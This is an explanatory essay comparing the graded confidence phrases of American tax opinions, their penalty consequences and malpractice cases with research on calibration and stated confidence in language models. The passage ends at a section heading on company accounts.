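# Tax opinion confidence levels as a model for how AI states uncertainty

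## Confidence, calibration and the words for them

A tax opinion is a formal written assessment by an adviser, usually a lawyer, of how a tax treatment would fare on its merits if the tax authority challenged it. American advisers grade their conclusions by how likely they are to be right, and seldom promise an outcome. They choose a phrase from a short ordered list, which runs from "reasonable basis" near the bottom through "more likely than not" to "will" at the top. Each phrase names a confidence level, and penalties, contracts and company accounts can depend on which one the adviser uses. AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language also produce uncertain conclusions, but they have no agreed list of phrases for stating that uncertainty.

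Suppose a company has paid to settle a lawsuit and wants to deduct the payment from its taxable income. It asks three advisers whether the deduction would survive a challenge by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. Adams says it "may well" survive. Baker puts the chance at 70%. Clark says it is "likely" to survive, and explains that she is using the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for American intelligence analysts. On that scale, "likely" means 55–80%.

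Adams has given a bare hedge, wording that signals only that he is less than fully certain. He will not have been wrong whether the deduction succeeds or fails. A thousand such answers would be no easier to check than one, because nobody knows what share of them should come true. David Mandel and Alan Barnes met this problem when they scored the forecasts in about six years of reports from a strategic intelligence unit. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), they report that roughly 16% of the forecasts used terms such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to count in the main analysis. Their *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) covers a larger collection of 3,622 forecasts, of which only 2,013 used probability words that they could turn into numbers.

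One lost case does not refute Baker's 70% either, but a reader who collects a hundred of his 70% answers and learns how the cases came out can count whether about seventy were right. The reader can check Clark's "likely" the same way, against a wider range of 55 to 80 in a hundred. Her term is less precise, but it avoids claiming that she can tell 70% from 72%, and a contract or a regulation can name that level and attach consequences to it.

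### Two ways of being right about uncertainty

This kind of counting measures two separate qualities. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of statements that prove correct. Discrimination is how reliably correct statements receive higher stated confidence than incorrect ones. Suppose the same three advisers now each answer 100 questions, state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and get 70 right.

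| Adviser | Stated confidence | Number correct | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | Yes | No | 0.21 |
| Baker | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | Yes | Yes | 0.15 |
| Clark | 100% on 60, 80% on 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | No | Yes | 0.22 |

Adams is perfectly calibrated, but he is little use to a client who has time to double-check only 40 of the 100 answers, because he gives no indication of which 40 to pick. Baker's client knows which ones to check. Clark sorts the questions as well as Baker does but overstates her confidence in both groups.

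The Brier score, in the last column, combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement proved correct and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Each of Baker's 54 correct answers at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of his 6 errors there adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 40%, the 16 correct answers add 0.36 each and the 24 errors 0.16 each. The total is 0.54 + 4.86 + 5.76 + 3.84 = 15, which over 100 statements gives 0.15. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes that the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

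Statisticians split the score into three terms:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. With 70% of answers correct, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three advisers. Adams's score stays at 0.21. Baker's sorting lowers his score by 0.06, to 0.15. Clark's sorting lowers hers by the same amount, but her overconfidence adds 0.07, so she ends up at 0.22, slightly worse than Adams, who states the same confidence every time. For the 1,514 intelligence forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored, the terms were 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016, or 0.074. That is a very good result, and most of the small calibration error came from underconfidence. It also shows that people can score worded forecasts at scale once each word is assigned a number.

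Clark's fault is the easier one to fix. Anyone with her record can read her "100%" as 90% and her "80%" as 40%, which makes her equivalent to Baker. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports this kind of adjustment on four language models. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Relabelling confidence levels cannot improve the order in which a speaker ranks its own answers, and the models' discrimination stayed weak, at 0.53–0.60 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting.

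Some AI systems behave like Adams, so a claim of "good calibration" means little by itself. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy brings the standard calibration error to zero. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports something close to this in small open models. The models answered 28% of 842 matched questions correctly, and their rescaled verbal confidence had a low calibration error because it stayed near that average. It was about half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones as a measure based on how far repeated answers agreed.

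Larger models can do a good deal better. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Matthew ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing among four options and saying "25%" scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, a little ahead of the one human tester at 0.105. Five of the 15 did worse than the guesser, and the worst scored 0.367. (The guesser also beats Adams's 0.21 without knowing anything, which is why Brier scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared directly.)

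### What a hedge leaves mixed together

Even a calibrated percentage covers only one of the things a client might want to know. When an adviser says "this probably works, but I'm not certain", the doubt may be about how likely the claim is to be true, how good the evidence behind that estimate is, or whether the adviser is willing to take responsibility for it.

The first two can easily vary independently. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, describe an analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election. She may give that number because a rigorous study showed the race was even, or because she knows nothing about it. Conversely, the chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled deck is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen, but both estimates are equally well supported.

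The difference between probability and confidence can change what a reader does. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had little doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme. But his analysts could find no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon, so he reported the judgment with "low confidence", and Bush declined to strike. A probability alone would not have told Bush how thin the evidence was, which mattered most to him.

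In classical decision theory, the quality of the evidence makes no difference to the choice once the probability is fixed. This argument is persuasive for a single bet that someone must take now, but less so when the reader can wait or ask for more research. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) argues that a statement of confidence is most useful when it tells the reader how much new information might change the probability. A tax adviser's 70% may rest on a line of settled cases, or on a reading of a statute that no court has yet considered. One adverse ruling could greatly lower the second estimate but hardly change the first.

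American intelligence agencies try to separate the likelihood of a judgment from the basis for it. ODNI requires analysts to state likelihood on its seven-step scale and forbids them to put a "confidence level", its term for the strength of that basis, in the same sentence. A research paper from the National Intelligence University reports that senior readers were confused when both appeared together. Tax lawyers use one phrase, but the question of evidence still arises in close cases. Robert Rothman, a practising tax lawyer, describes a dispute about this in *Tax Opinion Practice* (2011). Some advisers hold that either a conclusion or its opposite must be more likely than not, so an opinion on one side or the other is always possible. Rothman leans towards those who think that some questions are too close to call because the legal authorities give no basis for choosing. On this view, an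 adviser who lacks evidence should not issue a more-likely-than-not opinion, even though one side must in the abstract be more probable.

A speaker commits to a claim by staking something on it. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, treat expressed confidence as an invitation to trust. A confident speaker is more readily believed and loses more reputation if the claim proves false, while a speaker who says "I suppose that" avoids responsibility. A hedge can therefore reflect caution about blame without indicating how likely the claim is. Rothman notes that two advisers may both think a position just barely more likely than not to succeed, but differ on whether to put that belief "on the line" in a formal opinion.

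Pozzi and Mazzarella's two experiments also show that listeners judge confident speakers by their evidence as well as their results. Speakers who turned out to be wrong regained trust if they had had strong evidence, and speakers who turned out to be right lost trust if their evidence was weak. Scoring these speakers only on correct answers would reverse those judgments, so checking calibration cannot replace checking reasons.

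### Two sources of advice

A formal tax opinion combines likelihood, evidence and commitment in a signed document. Rothman places it at the top of a range that starts with telephone calls and emails, and lists seven uses for it. Clients commission opinions for their own comfort before a transaction, to satisfy a condition in a merger agreement, to persuade a partner or counterparty to permit something, to back the tax discussion in documents for investors, to defend against penalties, to support the figures in financial statements, and to decide how to report a completed deal. The readers therefore include boards of directors, counterparties, shareholders, securities regulators and financial auditors, but often not the IRS. Wood LLP, a tax law firm, advises clients that they will rarely want to give the IRS an opinion, because a balanced one includes the arguments against them. Long-form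 opinions include the reasoning, but opinions at the highest confidence level, "will", are often short and state only the conclusion, on the theory that a question that clear doesn't need pages of analysis.

A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next piece in an enormous body of writing, then train it further to give useful answers. Nothing in this training makes the writing less fluent where the model lacks knowledge. A model can describe an invented court case as fluently as a real one, because the form of a legal citation is easier to learn than the contents of every law report. When asked how sure it is, the model generates its answer by the same process. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) draws the strong conclusion that a model has learned how people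 express confidence but not how often they are right when they express it.

A model's stated confidence sometimes tracks its accuracy, but not always. When Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematical problems from three open models, fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below one half, and the models gave high values to wrong answers as well as right ones. Ghosh and colleagues asked small models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and got 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. When they then let the models pass and penalized errors, the models passed on more than a quarter of those same questions. In a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, however, the stated probabilities of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best models, spread across the whole range, and its answers were more often correct where the number was higher. Fluent wording doesn't necessarily show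 how sure a model is. A stated number sometimes does, but a user who sees only one answer can't tell whether it does in that case.

Tax practice also serves readers who cannot redo the analysis and must act on a phrase. It has three devices that might carry over to AI: fixed terms, a required method and consequences for the adviser. Fixed terms would let someone pool thousands of answers at each level and count how many were right, though a model that put "likely" on everything could pass that test, as Adams does. A required method would concern the evidence behind an answer. A model might, for example, have to look up and show the authorities before it uses a high level. Treasury rules already govern how American advisers prepare written tax advice, but they have proved hard to write. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the IRS withdrew one detailed set that practitioners widely considered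 unworkable and replaced it with a single standard. Consequences would supply commitment, but the analogy is weakest here because a lawyer has a licence, a reputation and money to lose. A model has none of these, so someone else would have to be accountable for its answers.

No established school of thought treats tax opinions as a template for AI, so the case for borrowing any of the three devices has to rest on how each works in law, how people read words for probability, and what experiments with language models have found.

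## The levels of confidence in American tax opinions

A tax position is the way a taxpayer treats an item on a return. The full list of phrases for grading one has eight levels. No single rule sets out all eight. Congress and the Treasury Department wrote most of them into tax law, professional bodies for lawyers and accountants supplied one, and the top two are customs among opinion writers.

| Level, weakest first | Meaning | Source |
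|---|---|---|
| Frivolous | No serious argument supports the position | Treasury regulations and practice rules |
| Not frivolous | Some argument supports it, however weak | Treasury regulations and practice rules |
| Reasonable basis | It rests reasonably on at least one recognized legal authority | Statute and Treasury regulation |
| Realistic possibility of success | A well-informed expert would give it about a one-in-three chance or better | Professional rules, and formerly a Treasury regulation |
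| Substantial authority | The authorities for it are substantial in weight beside those against it | Statute and Treasury regulation |
| More likely than not | It has a greater than 50% chance of success | Statute and Treasury regulation |
| Should | It will probably succeed, though a real risk remains | Custom |
| Will | Success is nearly assured | Custom |

Only "more likely than not" has a number in the current Treasury regulations. The main regulation, *Substantial understatement of income tax* (eCFR), defines it as a greater than 50% likelihood that the position would be upheld. Ventry and Borden (2014) argue in *Probability, Professionalism, and Protecting Taxpayers* that tax lawyers' professional duties require them to estimate a position's chances as a numerical range. Lawyers do have a duty to judge the merits, but for most levels the ranges come from commentators, who disagree about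 them.

### From "frivolous" to "will"

Ventry and Borden give a frivolous position less than a 5% chance of success, and one that is merely "not frivolous" a 5–10% chance. Circular 230, the Treasury's rulebook for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS, forbids them to advise clients to take frivolous positions in papers filed with the agency. According to IRS training slides (2024), "not frivolous" is the minimum standard for papers other than tax returns. A return must meet a higher standard, either substantial authority or a reasonable basis with disclosure, which usually means attaching a form that identifies the position.

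The Treasury calls "reasonable basis" a "relatively high standard of tax reporting" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), well above "not frivolous". A position that is "merely arguable" does not meet this standard. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, an overview from August 2026, quotes the same definition as current law and adds that a position generally qualifies if it rests reasonably on one or more of the authorities that the Treasury recognizes, such as a statute or a court case. One good authority may therefore be enough, even if the authorities on the other side are stronger.

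The next level is a realistic possibility of success. The Federal Bar Association's *Reliance on Authorities Penalties and Penalty Defenses* (2022) says a position meets this level if someone who knows tax law, after a reasonable and well-informed analysis, would give it about a one-in-three chance of success. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, still uses this level as the default for its members where the tax authority concerned has set no standard of its own.

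"Substantial authority" depends on how the weight of the authorities for a position compares with the weight of those against it. The Treasury places this level between "reasonable basis" and "more likely than not". The test is objective, so a taxpayer's sincere belief that the authorities are strong enough makes no difference. "More likely than not" is the highest level that the statute on penalties for return preparers requires, and it applies mainly to tax shelters. The preparer must analyse the facts and authorities and conclude in good faith that the position has a better than even chance of being upheld.

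No such statute requires a "should" or "will" opinion. Robert Wood, a tax lawyer at Wood LLP, writes in *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion Standards* (2019) that a substantial authority opinion ought to protect a client from penalties as well as a "should" opinion does, but that investors, lenders and counterparties often want the stronger opinion, and some transactions will not close without it. Advisers rarely write "will" or "not frivolous" opinions.

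"Substantial authority" is a lower level of confidence than "more likely than not", but the phrases can mislead a reader who has not seen them in order. In *Reasonable Basis, Underdog of Tax Opinions* (2022), Wood observes that "more likely than not" may strike a client as barely better than a coin toss, while "substantial authority" may sound like a strong endorsement.

### Percentages without a common source

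Two of the middle levels, substantial authority and reasonable basis, describe legal support rather than odds, so they have to be converted into percentages. People usually do this by placing each level between its neighbours. The Tax Adviser's *A substantial-authority scorecard and example for excluding Sec. 1202 gain* (2019) explains the common figure of 40% for substantial authority this way. The Treasury made the level stricter than "realistic possibility", which an earlier regulation had fixed at 33⅓%, and less strict than "more likely than not". About 40% lies between them. The same article traces the 20% figure for reasonable basis to an AICPA interpretation, which cites a 1999 study by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

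Other sources start reasonable basis at a lower or higher probability. The CALI textbook *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* puts it at about 10–20%, as Ventry and Borden do. The IRS office that disciplines practitioners put it at 25% in *Common Issues Presented to OPR and Best Practices to Address Them* (2021). Its acting director said "greater than 25%" in the IRS webinar *Professional Conduct in Tax Practice*, held after October 2025.

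Wood changed his figure for reasonable basis. In 2019 he put it at about one in three, the usual figure for "realistic possibility", a level his list leaves out. Another tax lawyer, Richard Lipton, then pointed out that this was too high and that the AICPA had settled on 20%. By August 2022 Wood was giving 20% or 25% and saying that there seemed to be no universal rule. He used both figures again that December in *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before Filing Taxes* (2022).

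| Source | Not frivolous | Reasonable basis | Realistic possibility | Substantial authority | Should | Will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventry and Borden, 2014 | 5–10% | 10–20% | Over 33% | 40–50% | – | – |
| CALI | – | 10–20% | – | About 40% | – | – |
| The Tax Adviser, 2019 | – | 20% | 33⅓% (former rule) | About 40% | – | – |
| Federal Bar Association, 2022 | – | 20% or more | 33% or more | – | – | – |
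| IRS, 2021 | – | 25% or more | About 33% or more | Over 25%, under 50% | – | – |
| IRS, after October 2025 | – | Over 25% | No figure | 40–50% | – | – |
| Wood, December 2019 | 10–20% | About 33% | – | About 40% | About 60% or more | 90% or more |
| Wood, August 2022 | 10–20% | 20% or 25% | – | About 40% | 60% or more | 90% or more |
| Wood, December 2022 | 10–20% | About 20% or 25% | – | About 40% | About 60% | "Nearly assured" |

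Some of these differences would change what an adviser may do. According to Ventry and Borden, a position with a 15% chance has a reasonable basis, so a client could put it on a return if they disclose it. On Wood's figures, the same position is only "not frivolous", and the client cannot put it on a return.

The 2021 IRS slides also put two of the levels in the wrong order. They start substantial authority just above 25% and realistic possibility at about 33%, although substantial authority is supposed to be the stricter test. A position with a 30% chance of success would then have substantial authority but not a realistic possibility of success. The later webinar restored the order by moving substantial authority to 40–50%, although the Treasury had not changed the regulation in the meantime.

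The sources disagree partly because some define the levels as ranges and others as minimums. Ventry and Borden give ranges with gaps between them, so a position with a 25% chance falls between two levels. Wood treats each level as a minimum, so an adviser who writes "reasonable basis" is saying the chance is at least that high and may privately think it is higher. Reading every figure as a minimum removes the gaps, but the minimum for reasonable basis would still be 10%, 20% or 25%, depending on whom the adviser follows.

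"Should" has the same problem, but worse, because only custom defines it. Wood's figures from 2019 and August 2022 are minimums, so "should" covers everything from 60% to 90%, where "will" begins. His December 2022 figure of "about 60%" is closer to a point estimate, which would leave no phrase for a position with an 80% chance. A reader could reasonably take a "should" opinion to mean a 60% chance or a nearly 90% chance.

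### Weighing the authorities

The regulation on substantial authority, Treasury Regulation 1.6662-4(d), gives no percentage for that level, but it describes in detail how to reach it. An adviser first collects every recognized authority relevant to the question, including the unfavourable ones. These authorities include statutes, regulations (even proposed ones), tax treaties, court cases and congressional committee reports. They also include much of what the IRS produces, such as revenue rulings (its published interpretations of the law) and private letter rulings (its answers to individual taxpayers).

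Textbooks, journal articles and the opinions of tax professionals, however eminent, do not count as authority. A client therefore can't raise a position to substantial authority by collecting favourable opinions, although the cases those opinions cite may add weight. An authority also stops counting once a body with the power to overrule it has done so.

The adviser then weighs the remaining authorities by their relevance, their persuasiveness and the type of document. A case with some similar facts is not particularly relevant if it differs materially in others. A ruling that explains how the law applies to the facts is ordinarily more persuasive than one that only states a conclusion. A revenue ruling outweighs a private letter ruling on the same issue. Private letter rulings lose weight with age, and after ten years they generally carry very little. They also lose weight if the IRS has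 deleted details that might have affected the result.

An adviser cannot make this judgment just by counting documents, since a sound reading of the statute can be substantial authority even if no case or ruling supports it. The adviser generally ignores where the taxpayer lives when deciding how much weight to give a court case, but a controlling precedent from the taxpayer's own federal court of appeals is substantial authority by itself.

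Two opposed positions can both have substantial authority, because the authority for a position only has to be substantial relative to the authority against it, not greater. Suppose a question has two possible answers, whose chances add up to 100%. If the threshold is 40%, both answers qualify as long as the better one has no more than a 60% chance. If the threshold is just above 25%, as in the 2021 IRS slides, both can qualify even when the split is almost 75 to 25. Two advisers can therefore give two clients opposite opinions about the same payment, both at the substantial authority level, without either adviser making a mistake. At the "more likely than not" level, only one of the two answers can qualify.

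### One position, worked through

The company in the earlier example paid to settle a lawsuit. It wants to deduct the whole payment this year, but the IRS would make it spread the cost over many years. Baker, its adviser, finds that the statute is unclear and gathers the authorities below. The authorities are invented, and so are the points, because the Treasury doesn't assign any.

| Authority | Side | Baker's reason for the weight | Points |
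|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the statute | For | A sound argument from an unclear text | 4 |
| Tax Court decision | For | Full reasoning, but somewhat different facts | 6 |
| Private letter ruling | For | Conflicts with a later revenue ruling, so no longer an authority | 0 |
| Law firm's opinion | For | Not an authority | 0 |
| Revenue ruling | Against | Full reasoning and nearly identical facts | 7 |
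| Committee report | Against | A brief remark | 3 |
| District court decision | Against | States a result without reasons | 2 |

The favourable authorities have 10 of the 22 points, or 45%. If Baker treats that share as the level of confidence, the deduction has substantial authority but is not more likely than not to succeed.

Now suppose that a court of appeals in another part of the country reverses the Tax Court decision. The company could never appeal to that court, so under the regulation the Tax Court decision still counts unless the Tax Court itself adopts the new view. The appeals court's decision joins the other side, however. If Baker gives it 8 points, the favourable share falls to 10 out of 30, or 33%. The deduction has dropped to a reasonable basis, and the company should now disclose it. (On the IRS's 2021 figures it would have kept substantial authority.)

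If the reversal comes from the company's own court of appeals, the Tax Court decision drops off the list, leaving 4 points out of 24, or 17%. Ventry and Borden would count that as a reasonable basis, but the IRS would not. The 17% is a share of the legal weight, and Baker's honest forecast of the chance of winning would probably be lower, because that court would ordinarily follow its own precedent.

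The Tax Adviser's scorecard applies the method to a real question. American law exempts gains on certain small-business shares from tax, and a partner can claim the exemption for shares that a partnership holds. The question is how far the exemption extends to a carried interest, a partner's right to a share of profits beyond the capital the partner put in. The statute was ambiguous, so the authors began by assigning a probability of about 50% to each of two readings that included the carried interest.

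They then turned to 2007 Treasury regulations on a closely related exemption. Those regulations counted only capital, which lowered the confidence level. According to its published explanation, the Treasury had first proposed to count shares of profit as well, but dropped the idea partly because commentators feared the rule would be hard to administer. That raised the position to substantial authority. But another sentence in the explanation tied the exemption to an investment of capital, and they ended at a reasonable basis, with disclosure required.

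A single document had moved the level three times. After the opening 50%, the authors gave no figure for any of these steps, so another careful adviser could have stopped one step earlier. They also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so an adviser today would have to weigh the 2007 regulations afresh.

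Wood thinks it is normal for competent advisers to differ by one level, such as when one writes "more likely than not" and another writes "should". If one writes "reasonable basis" and another writes "will", he suspects that somebody has misunderstood the facts or the law.

The facts matter as much as the legal authorities, because every confidence level assumes that the opinion describes the facts correctly. Wood describes how an adviser under pressure to state a higher level may change an assumption instead of the legal analysis, for example by assuming that two companies are unrelated. Circular 230 limits this by requiring advisers to base written advice on reasonable assumptions and to ask questions when what a client tells them looks incorrect or incomplete.

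### Why the chance of escaping examination does not count

The IRS examines few returns, so most weak positions go unchallenged. Under the regulation, the chance of avoiding an audit is irrelevant to both substantial authority and reasonable basis. Circular 230 extends the rule to written advice in general. An adviser must not "take into account the possibility that a tax return will not be audited" (quoted in Brackney, 2026, *Tax & Ethics*). The adviser must also ignore the possibility that an examiner will miss the issue. The AICPA similarly says its members should not recommend a position that they know exploits the way a tax authority selects returns.

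Suppose that tax opinions counted the chance of avoiding an audit, and that the IRS examined one return in a hundred and always challenged the position when it did. A position with a 10% chance on the merits would survive 99.1% of the time, because 99% of returns would not be examined and a tenth of the remaining 1% would win. A position with a 60% chance would survive 99.6% of the time. Both would qualify for a "will" opinion, so the confidence levels would no longer separate strong positions from weak ones.

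Each level therefore describes the chance that a position would succeed if the IRS challenged it. Wood remarks that the percentages assume an examination rate of 100%, although adviser and client both know that the real rate is far lower. Until 2014, a stricter rule in Circular 230, which CALI reprints, also required advisers writing certain formal opinions to ignore the chance that the IRS would settle the issue. The current provision, as Brackney quotes it, does not mention settlement.

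### How the phrases got their present places

In 1965 the American Bar Association (ABA) said in Formal Opinion 314 that lawyers could freely urge the position most favourable to a client as long as it had a reasonable basis. Formal Opinion 346, revised in 1982, required a lawyer assessing a marketed tax shelter to state whether its main tax benefits would probably be realized, would probably not be realized, or had an even chance.

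The substantial authority standard dates from about the same time and applied to returns due after 1982. The Treasury defined it in a March 1985 regulation, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial authority* (2002) reprints. Under that regulation, a position that was arguable but "fairly unlikely to prevail in court" had a reasonable basis but not substantial authority. The regulation's list of authorities was shorter than today's and left out proposed regulations and most private letter rulings. When the Treasury later lengthened the list, some positions could gain support without any change in the underlying law.

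Also in 1985, the ABA replaced its old test with a stricter one. Under Formal Opinion 85-352, a lawyer advising on a return had to believe in good faith that the position had a realistic possibility of success in litigation. The Treasury later adopted the phrase for people who prepare returns and defined it as a one-in-three chance.

"Reasonable basis" has become harder to meet since 1985. An arguable position that was fairly unlikely to win met the standard then, but a "merely arguable" one does not meet the present definition. In 1993 Congress raised the standard for disclosed positions from "not frivolous" to "reasonable basis", according to the Federal Register. The Treasury then tied the phrase to its list of authorities in a rule published in the Federal Register (1998). Brackney's teaching slides from April 2026 still give a version of the 1985 wording, two slides before the current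 definition.

Congress changed the standard for return preparers twice in less than a year and a half. In May 2007 it replaced "realistic possibility" with "more likely than not" for positions that the return did not disclose. Taxpayers still needed only substantial authority. A position with a 45% chance could therefore be safe for the client but expose the preparer to a penalty, which gave the preparer a personal reason to insist on disclosure. In October 2008 Congress lowered the preparer's standard to substantial authority and backdated the change to 2007, as The Tax Adviser reports. On the usual figures, the minimum for preparers rose from 33% to over 50%, then fell to about 40%.

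The Treasury last amended Circular 230 in 2014. It proposed further changes in December 2024, and at the time of the IRS webinar the agency could not say when they would become final.

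## What depends on the level: penalties, reliance and liability

A taxpayer who loses a dispute with the IRS owes the unpaid tax and interest, whatever an adviser wrote beforehand. The adviser's confidence level can determine whether the taxpayer and the person who prepared the return also pay penalties. For a company, it also determines whether the tax saving may appear in the accounts.

### Penalties for clients and preparers

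Section 6662 of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code adds a 20% penalty to an underpayment that results from negligence or a "substantial understatement" of income tax, among other causes. An individual's understatement is substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax. For most corporations, the threshold is 10% of the correct tax, but never less than $10,000 or more than $10 million. A position with substantial authority does not count towards the understatement. A position with only a reasonable basis is also excluded if the taxpayer discloses the relevant facts with the return.

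Suppose the deduction in Baker's example cuts the company's tax this year from $5 million to $4 million, and the IRS later successfully challenges it. The company owes the $1 million plus interest. If the position had substantial authority, there is no penalty. If it had only a reasonable basis and the company did not disclose it, the penalty is $200,000. Disclosure would have avoided that penalty, so the law in effect lets a taxpayer take a weaker position in exchange for making it easier for the IRS to find.

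Preparers face a separate penalty under section 6694. According to The Tax Adviser, it applies if the preparer knew or should have known of an unreasonable position, and it is the greater of $1,000 or half the preparer's income from that return. For wilful or reckless conduct, it rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of that income. If Baker charges $30,000 to prepare the company's return, he risks a $15,000 penalty, or $22,500 if he is reckless. The size of the deduction changes his penalty only if it raises his fee.

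The required level is higher for tax shelters. An arrangement is a shelter if avoiding or evading federal income tax is "a significant purpose" of it. Before 1997, it had to be the principal purpose, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Accuracy-Related and Fraud Penalties* (2021). Neither substantial authority nor disclosure removes a shelter item from the client's understatement. Until Congress repealed this exception in 2004, individuals could still avoid the penalty if they had substantial authority and reasonably believed that the position was more likely than not correct. Preparers still avoid their own penalty at "more likely than not", whether or not the return discloses the position.

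The table shows who faces a penalty if a position fails, the understatement is substantial and nobody has a separate excuse.

| Highest level the position reaches | Ordinary position, no disclosure | Ordinary position, with disclosure | Tax shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | Client and preparer | Client and preparer | Client and preparer |
| Reasonable basis | Client and preparer | Neither | Client and preparer |
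| Substantial authority | Neither | Neither | Client and preparer |
| More likely than not | Neither | Neither | Client only |

"Should" and "will" are missing because they give no more protection here than "more likely than not".

### Relying on an adviser

Section 6664, which OpenJurist reproduces, separately cancels the penalty if the taxpayer had reasonable cause for the underpayment and acted in good faith. Courts consider the taxpayer's knowledge, experience and effort to get the tax right. Professional advice can be enough, but only if the adviser was competent and had no conflicts of interest, and the taxpayer supplied accurate facts and actually relied on the advice.

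This defence usually has no minimum confidence level. The opinion is evidence of how the client behaved, so a client can escape the penalty even if the adviser gave the position too high a confidence level. The defence is harder to use for reportable transactions, which are deals that taxpayers must report to the IRS because of their potential for abuse. It then requires disclosure, substantial authority and a reasonable belief that the treatment was more likely than not correct.

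Courts have long disregarded transactions that lack economic substance, meaning roughly that they change little except the tax bill. In 2010 Congress wrote this doctrine into the statute and attached a penalty of 20%, or 40% if the transaction is not disclosed. Reasonable cause is no defence to this penalty, so even a "will" opinion from an excellent firm would not protect the client from it.

### The work behind the opinion

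The penalty rules set the level a position must reach, and Circular 230 governs the work an adviser must do before choosing a level. From 2005 to June 2014, its section 10.35 set detailed requirements for "covered opinions", which included much of the written advice on transactions with a tax-avoidance purpose. The adviser had to identify every relevant fact, avoid unreasonable assumptions, relate the law to the facts and reach a conclusion on each significant tax issue. An opinion that fell short of "more likely than not" on an issue had to disclose that. Opinions used to market a transaction also needed an overall evaluation.

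Advisers could keep many documents out of this category by adding a notice that the client could not use the advice to avoid penalties. Many firms put the notice at the foot of every email, including those unrelated to tax, so a reader could learn nothing from it about any particular piece of advice.

Ventry and Borden call the old rules in section 10.35 "over-particularized, rigid, and burdensome". The Treasury replaced them with what it described as a "comprehensive, principles-based approach". Section 10.37 now applies to all written advice on federal tax matters. Advisers must make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts, consider those they know or should know, and apply the law to the facts. Their assumptions, including those about future events, must be reasonable. Ventry and Borden stress that much of section 10.35 survives in these duties. The Treasury said it kept firm standards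 because it still saw a risk that promoters would use written opinions to sell abusive transactions.

Unlike the old section, section 10.37 does not require advisers to set out the facts and reasoning in the document. A two-line email can comply if the work behind it was sound. This makes routine advice cheaper, but someone who later wants to check the confidence level may have to ask for the adviser's files.

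An adviser who breaks these rules risks a fine, censure, suspension or disbarment from practice before the IRS. Advisers can be disciplined over a return position only if they act wilfully, recklessly or through gross incompetence. Ventry and Borden think the Treasury's disciplinary office takes this work more seriously than state bar boards do, and they quote a description of those boards as "notoriously underfunded". Circular 230 also requires advisers to tell clients which penalties are reasonably likely to apply and whether disclosure would avoid them.

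### When a wrong opinion is a breach

A client who loses money can also sue the adviser for malpractice. The client must show that the advice fell below the standard of competent practitioners and that this caused the loss. Showing that the opinion proved wrong is not enough, because even a sound estimate leaves some chance that the tax position will fail.

An adviser can still be liable for sounding too sure. In 1975 Ralph Williams asked the Boston law firm Gaston Snow whether he could give up his interests in two family trusts without owing gift tax. The firm told him he could and confirmed in writing that there would be "no Federal gift tax liability". His brother and sister relied on the same advice.

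The law was unsettled. The Tax Court had held that people had to give up such an interest within a reasonable time after learning of it, and the Williamses had known of theirs for years. In 1973 a federal appeals court was more lenient, but its ruling applied only in its own region. The Supreme Court adopted the stricter rule in 1982, by six votes to three. The family paid the tax with interest in 1986.

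In *Williams v. Ely* (Wilkins, 1996), the highest court of Massachusetts accepted that the firm's view had been reasonable when it gave the advice. It still held the firm negligent, because the "apparent certainty" of the opinion denied the family a chance to weigh the risk and choose another plan. The trial judge had found that a competent lawyer in 1975 would have mentioned the risk, and that the family would have kept their interests if they had known of it. Two of the siblings knew that the firm did not guarantee its opinion, but this did not excuse the firm.

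On this reasoning, Gaston Snow could have given the same conclusion at a lower confidence level without breaching its duty. Although people generally know that lawyers can be wrong, the firm still had to tell the family that this question was open. Other courts need not agree. Nitikman (2023) examines the Canadian position and concludes that there is no "one-size-fits-all" answer to whether an adviser must warn a client that an opinion may be wrong.

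### The 50% line in company accounts

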